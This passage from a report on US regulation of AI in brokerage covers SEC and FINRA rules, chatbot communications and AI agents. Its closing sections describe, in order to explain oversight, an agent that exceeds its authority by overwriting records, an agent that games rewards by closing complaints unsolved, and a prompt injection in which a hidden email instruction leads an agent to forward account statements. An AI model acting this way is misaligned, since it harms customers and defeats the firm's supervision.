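The SEC began to consider whether the rules themselves were adequate. In its *Request for Information and Comments* (2021), published on 1 September with a one-month deadline, it asked about "digital engagement practices", the features that brokerage apps and websites use to hold customers' attention, such as prizes, notifications, chatbots and digital confetti after a trade. The SEC cited FINRA's 2020 report when it described how the AI tools behind these features can find out what influences customers and adjust the features for different groups.

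The SEC recognised that these features could make investing more accessible and encourage people to save for retirement, but it was concerned that they could also lead people to trade too often or take risks that did not suit them. It asked for evidence from psychology and from studies of gambling and addiction, and asked whether customers realised that an app was influencing them.

The SEC's proposal *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) went much further than FINRA's report. Predictive data analytics means finding patterns in large sets of data to predict what will happen. The proposal would have required broker-dealers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise the effect of certain conflicts of interest in their use of such technology with investors, adopt written policies, and keep additional records.

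The SEC was concerned that software could put a firm's interests ahead of its customers' without anyone intending it. Suppose a brokerage firm earns money on each trade and has a million customers. One notification leads 2% of them to trade, and another leads 5%. A model trained to increase trading will choose the second, which produces 30,000 more trades, whether or not they are good for the customers. A single human broker could not influence so many people at once.

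The SEC wrote that existing investor protections might not cover some uses of this technology, and that the regulatory framework "should be updated". For example, Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker-dealer makes a recommendation, and a notification that a share price has moved may not count as one. SIFMA had been unable to identify this kind of gap in 2020.

SIFMA opposed the proposal with much the same argument it had made to FINRA. In a statement published by Finextra as *Sifma hits out at SEC's proposed new rules*, it called the existing regime "robust, reasonable, and effective" and accused the SEC of offering no evidence for new rules. SIFMA also objected that the proposal would burden many uses of technology unrelated to the SEC's concerns. This objection had merit, because the SEC's description of the technology went well beyond AI and included even lookup tables, which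 are lists in which a program finds a stored value. But a narrower rule could have addressed the objection and still covered models that encourage customers to trade.

The SEC had approved the proposal by three votes to two, as ICI, a trade association for investment funds, noted in its comments. Commissioner Uyeda (2023) wrote that he could not support it. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reported that consumer groups supported the proposal and six industry associations opposed it. One argument against the proposal was that it would push firms from brokerage towards advisory services, although most small investors get their advice from brokers.

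The SEC never adopted the rule. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025) dates the withdrawal notice to 12 June 2025 and lists other abandoned proposals, including one on outsourcing by investment advisers. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal to return to the subject. A broker-dealer whose model selects notifications to increase trading is therefore still subject to the general rules on supervision and conduct.

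## Guidance on generative AI and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

FINRA responded to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, by reminding firms of their existing obligations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued 27 June 2024), FINRA wrote that its rules are intended to be technology-neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The notice created no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. FINRA cited the 2020 report twice, first to show that it had dealt with AI before and then as further reading.

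### What Regulatory Notice 24-09 added

Much of the notice repeated points from the 2020 report. FINRA again relied on Rule 3110, its supervision rule, told firms to evaluate tools before deploying them, and named privacy and bias among the concerns. In the notice's examples, which were new, a registered representative might use a tool to find a passage in the firm's procedures or summarise the firm's research, and a surveillance tool might write up possible insider trading for compliance staff.

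In 2024, FINRA wrote that a firm using generative AI in its supervision, for instance to review emails, "should address" model risk management and the model's reliability in its policies. That was firmer than the 2020 report's "may wish to consider". But in its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA wrote only that these policies "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, and left out model risk management. A cautious firm should follow the 2024 wording, because it would be hard to defend a supervisory system as reasonably designed if nobody had tested the model it relies on.

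The notice covers tools that a firm builds and tools that it buys, including AI features inside products the firm already has. Covering those features goes beyond the 2020 report's advice on vendors. For example, a firm might have approved a video-call program in 2021 and found that a 2024 update lets it write summaries of client meetings. The firm has to supervise this use of generative AI even if nobody there decided to adopt it.

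There is a good case for reminders of this kind, because FINRA can issue them without the SEC's approval and a technology-neutral rule still applies when the technology changes. If FINRA had written an AI rule in 2020, the rule would probably have been designed for price-prediction models and simple virtual assistants. SIFMA opposed new AI rules that year. Robert Cruz, whom FINRA describes as a compliance vendor, later took a similar view of record-keeping, writing in *Robert Cruz Comment On Regulatory Notice 25-07* that rules should be "technology agnostic".

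A reminder gives firms little specific guidance. FINRA wrote that generative AI could affect "virtually every area" of a firm's obligations, which is true but does not tell a compliance officer where to start. It invited firms to request interpretations, talk to the FINRA analyst who monitors them, and suggest changes to its rules. Large firms have lawyers for this, but a small firm may not want to ask its regulator whether a tool it already uses breaks a rule.

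### Chatbots and the rule on customer communications

On 10 May 2024, FINRA answered two questions about AI in its published answers on Rule 2210, which governs communications with the public. It wrote that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool produces them. The usual standards therefore apply to a chatbot's answers, which must be fair and balanced and must not mislead.

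The second answer, on how to supervise a chatbot, is harder to apply because it depends on who receives the chatbot's messages and how many people do. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is "correspondence", which firms can review under flexible procedures. A message to more than 25 is a "retail communication", which a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must generally approve before use. Some retail communications are exempt from this approval, including those that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that a chatbot's exchange with a single customer would probably be correspondence, while a standard reply sent to more than 25 people in a month would probably be a retail communication.

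Suppose 40 customers ask a firm's chatbot in one month whether the firm offers a bond fund. If the chatbot words each answer differently, each answer looks like correspondence. But if it sends all 40 the same promotional text, a principal should have approved that text before it was sent. A language model might do either, and the firm may not know which until the customers have read the answers.

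In Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers*, an official named Sochard explained the new answers but hesitated when asked how FINRA's 2008 guidance on ghostwritten materials applies to text written by AI. The outlet concluded that regulations still did not clearly define many areas of AI.

FINRA also requested comment on record-keeping in *Supporting Modern Member Workplaces* (Regulatory Notice 25-07), issued on 14 April 2025. It acknowledged that newer communication tools had raised "novel questions" about firms' ability to comply with record-keeping rules, and asked what difficulties firms had with chatbots and with AI-generated transcripts and summaries of meetings. Proofpoint had already asked FINRA about transcripts in 2020. The notice cited the 2020 report as one of FINRA's earlier resources on AI.

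FINRA cannot settle the matter alone, because the main record-keeping rule is the SEC's. That rule covers communications relating to a broker-dealer's "business as such", which it does not define. Cruz replied that ambiguity was not what made records hard to capture, and he wanted the rules limited to records that are easier to capture and keep. This would save firms money, but the hardest records to capture may be the ones a customer needs in a dispute, such as a long exchange with a chatbot. Investors' lawyers also responded to the request, in PIABA's *Comment Letter Regarding FINRA Regulatory Notice 25-07* (2025), but no investor group had commented on the 2020 report.

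### The proposal to change Rule 2210

In July 2026, partly because of AI, FINRA proposed dropping the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use (*Communications with the Public*, Regulatory Notice 26-14). Each firm would instead adopt written procedures that determine which categories need approval, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, whether the message makes a recommendation, and whether it appears tailored to one person. A firm that chose not to review everything in advance would have to train its staff and check that they follow the procedures.

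Industry participants had complained that the current rule was too prescriptive for AI-generated content, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted. For example, if a chatbot sends 10,000 promotional messages a day and a principal needs two minutes to read each one, the firm needs about 42 principals working eight hours a day to approve them. Under the proposal, a firm could focus on the tool that writes the messages. FINRA suggested that firms consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review that tool.

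FINRA's figures suggest that human approval is an imperfect safeguard. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use, and found that 10% did not fully comply with the rule. A principal should have approved nearly all of the 172,898 before they were used. However, some of the faults were technical, and the failure rate might have been higher without approval. The figures also do not show which communications were written by AI.

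FINRA expects the change to cause no "material loss of investor protections", because the content standards would stay the same and firms would remain responsible for meeting them. That is plausible for a firm that tests its chatbot well, but at a firm with weak procedures, more bad messages would reach customers before anyone at the firm saw them.

FINRA took comments until 11 September 2026. It asked, among other things, how firms supervise AI-generated communications and how FINRA could help them use AI efficiently while protecting investors. The proposed change would need to go through the SEC before binding firms. The proposal cites Regulatory Notice 24-09 but not the 2020 report.

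The proposal weakens the claim that regulators need only remind firms of technology-neutral rules. The approval requirement is worded neutrally and applies to both leaflets and chatbots, but it works only if firms produce communications slowly enough for people to read them all first. SIFMA saw no gap in the rules in 2020, but by 2025 it was among the many commenters that FINRA lists as raising recommendations and concerns about Rule 2210.

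### The oversight reports of 2025 and 2026

FINRA's Annual Regulatory Oversight Report describes findings from its examinations and other oversight, along with practices that firms may consider. The reports first discussed generative AI in the January 2024 edition, and FINRA referred readers to that discussion in Regulatory Notice 24-09. Nicholson's *New FINRA Report Warns of Gen AI, Cyber Fraud, and Vendor Risk* incorrectly dates the first discussion to the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition seems to have added little. The law firm Shumaker writes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* that FINRA "scarcely mentioned" AI there beyond noting that it was an emerging technology.

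FINRA published the 2026 edition on 9 December 2025, with a section on generative AI. In its announcement, FINRA wrote that firms had first used the technology for internal processes and finding information, and that the most common use was summarising documents and extracting details from them. InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus* counts more than a dozen types of use in FINRA's list, including translation and coding. Firms were mostly using generative AI to help their own staff, much as they had used machine learning in 2020.

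The advice on governance is close to that in the 2020 report, which FINRA lists as a resource. FINRA again suggested clear policies, thorough testing, and a formal approval process that involves business and technology experts.

The advice on monitoring is more specific to generative AI. FINRA suggested that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. One reason is hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. A tool that summarises a 60-page prospectus may state the wrong fee in a fluent sentence, and a supervisor who reads only the summary will not notice, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the originals. The logs may also contain customer information that the firm must then protect.

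FINRA no longer discussed explainability separately. The test firms described in 2020, removing one input at a time, works much better for a credit model with 20 known inputs than for a chatbot, whose input can be any text a customer types. Checking outputs is a reasonable substitute, but it may show that an answer was wrong without showing why.

The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) also suggests that firms train staff and give them approved AI tools. Employees without an approved tool may use one their firm cannot see, which leaves the firm with no logs to check.

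### How suggestions become expectations

FINRA wrote in the 2026 edition that firms "may want to consider" these practices, but lawyers gave their clients a stronger message. Shumaker wrote that generative AI was now a supervised technology that "demands the same compliance rigor as any critical system". Goodwin (2026) described the edition as a key signal of where FINRA would direct its resources in the next round of examinations. These readings support SIFMA's 2020 warning that guidance tends to become required practice, but they come from firms that sell compliance advice and have little reason to tell clients that a suggestion is optional.

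To discipline a firm whose chatbot misled customers, FINRA would still need to apply a rule, such as Rule 2210 for the content or Rule 3110 for the supervision. A more lenient SEC is unlikely to make these duties matter less. Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era*, warned broker-dealers not to mistake the SEC's new enforcement agenda for a change in what regulators care about.

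### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little or no human involvement. A chatbot might draft a letter about a change of address, while an agent might also update the customer's record and send the letter. FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in the 2026 edition, according to Debevoise.

The following month Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described what firms had told its staff. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, wrote that agents were moving from discussion into "early practical deployment". He listed six types that firms were beginning to explore:

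- agents that converse with users and carry out their requests
- software development agents
- fraud detection agents
- agents that monitor trading and possible money laundering
- agents that run business processes
- agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades

Ruppert did not cite the 2020 report, and he said his post created no new duties. But he wrote that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. This concession is important because Rule 3110 developed around supervising people. A supervisor can ask an employee why he moved a customer's money, and can usually expect him to know that a $5 million transfer from a pensioner's account is odd. Ruppert noted that agents lack such tacit knowledge.

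The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and argues that a firm's obligations change materially once AI can act as well as write. FINRA maintains that the rules are the same. The two views can be reconciled because Rule 3110 requires supervision that is reasonable for the firm's business. Supervision that was reasonable for a tool that drafts letters may be inadequate for a tool that changes accounts.

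FINRA warned that an agent may act beyond the authority its user meant to give it. For example, an employee might ask an agent to resolve differences between two sets of customer records, expecting a list of proposed corrections, and the agent might overwrite one set instead. FINRA also warned about poorly designed rewards. An agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

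Outsiders may also try to redirect an agent. In March 2026 FINRA released a resource on the basics of generative AI. According to FINRA's *Guidance* page, it covers prompt injection and what it means for firms of different sizes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email to a brokerage could contain a hidden instruction to forward a customer's account statements. An agent with access to the statements might send them, while a chatbot that can only summarise the email might produce a strange summary.

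### The 2027 edition

FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, double the share a year earlier. Because this figure comes from what firms told FINRA directly, it is clearly better evidence than the survey figures the 2020 report borrowed from other sources.

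The figure counts firms, so a brokerage with ten employees weighs as much as one with 20,000, and it does not show how much of a firm's work involves AI. It also relies on firms' own reports. Some may have overlooked AI features in software they already owned, and part of the increase may come from firms newly reporting tools they already used.

The new edition identifies agents as an emerging risk. Almazora reports FINRA's concern that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors, and that limited auditability can worsen these risks. Errors compound because each step uses the result of the one before. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it completes a ten-step task correctly about 82% of the time and a 20-step task about 67% of the time. When auditability is limited, a person who sees a wrong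 final result may struggle to find the step that caused it.

FINRA suggested giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems and keeping them out of those used for trading, payments or account changes. These limits are similar to those it recommended for autonomous models in 2020. An agent without access to the payment system cannot send money directly to a thief, even if it follows a hidden instruction in an email.

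But this safeguard would rule out one of the six types of agent on Ruppert's list, the type that executes trades, because it needs access to a trading system. A firm that wants such an agent would need other protections, such as limiting the size of the agent's orders or having a person approve each one. Waiting for approval would remove much of the speed that makes the agent attractive.

FINRA also suggested detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Without clear authority in advance, an employee who sees an agent behaving strangely may not dare to stop another department's system. Even if the shutdown is prompt, the agent may already have changed hundreds of records, and the firm will need the logs to find out which ones.
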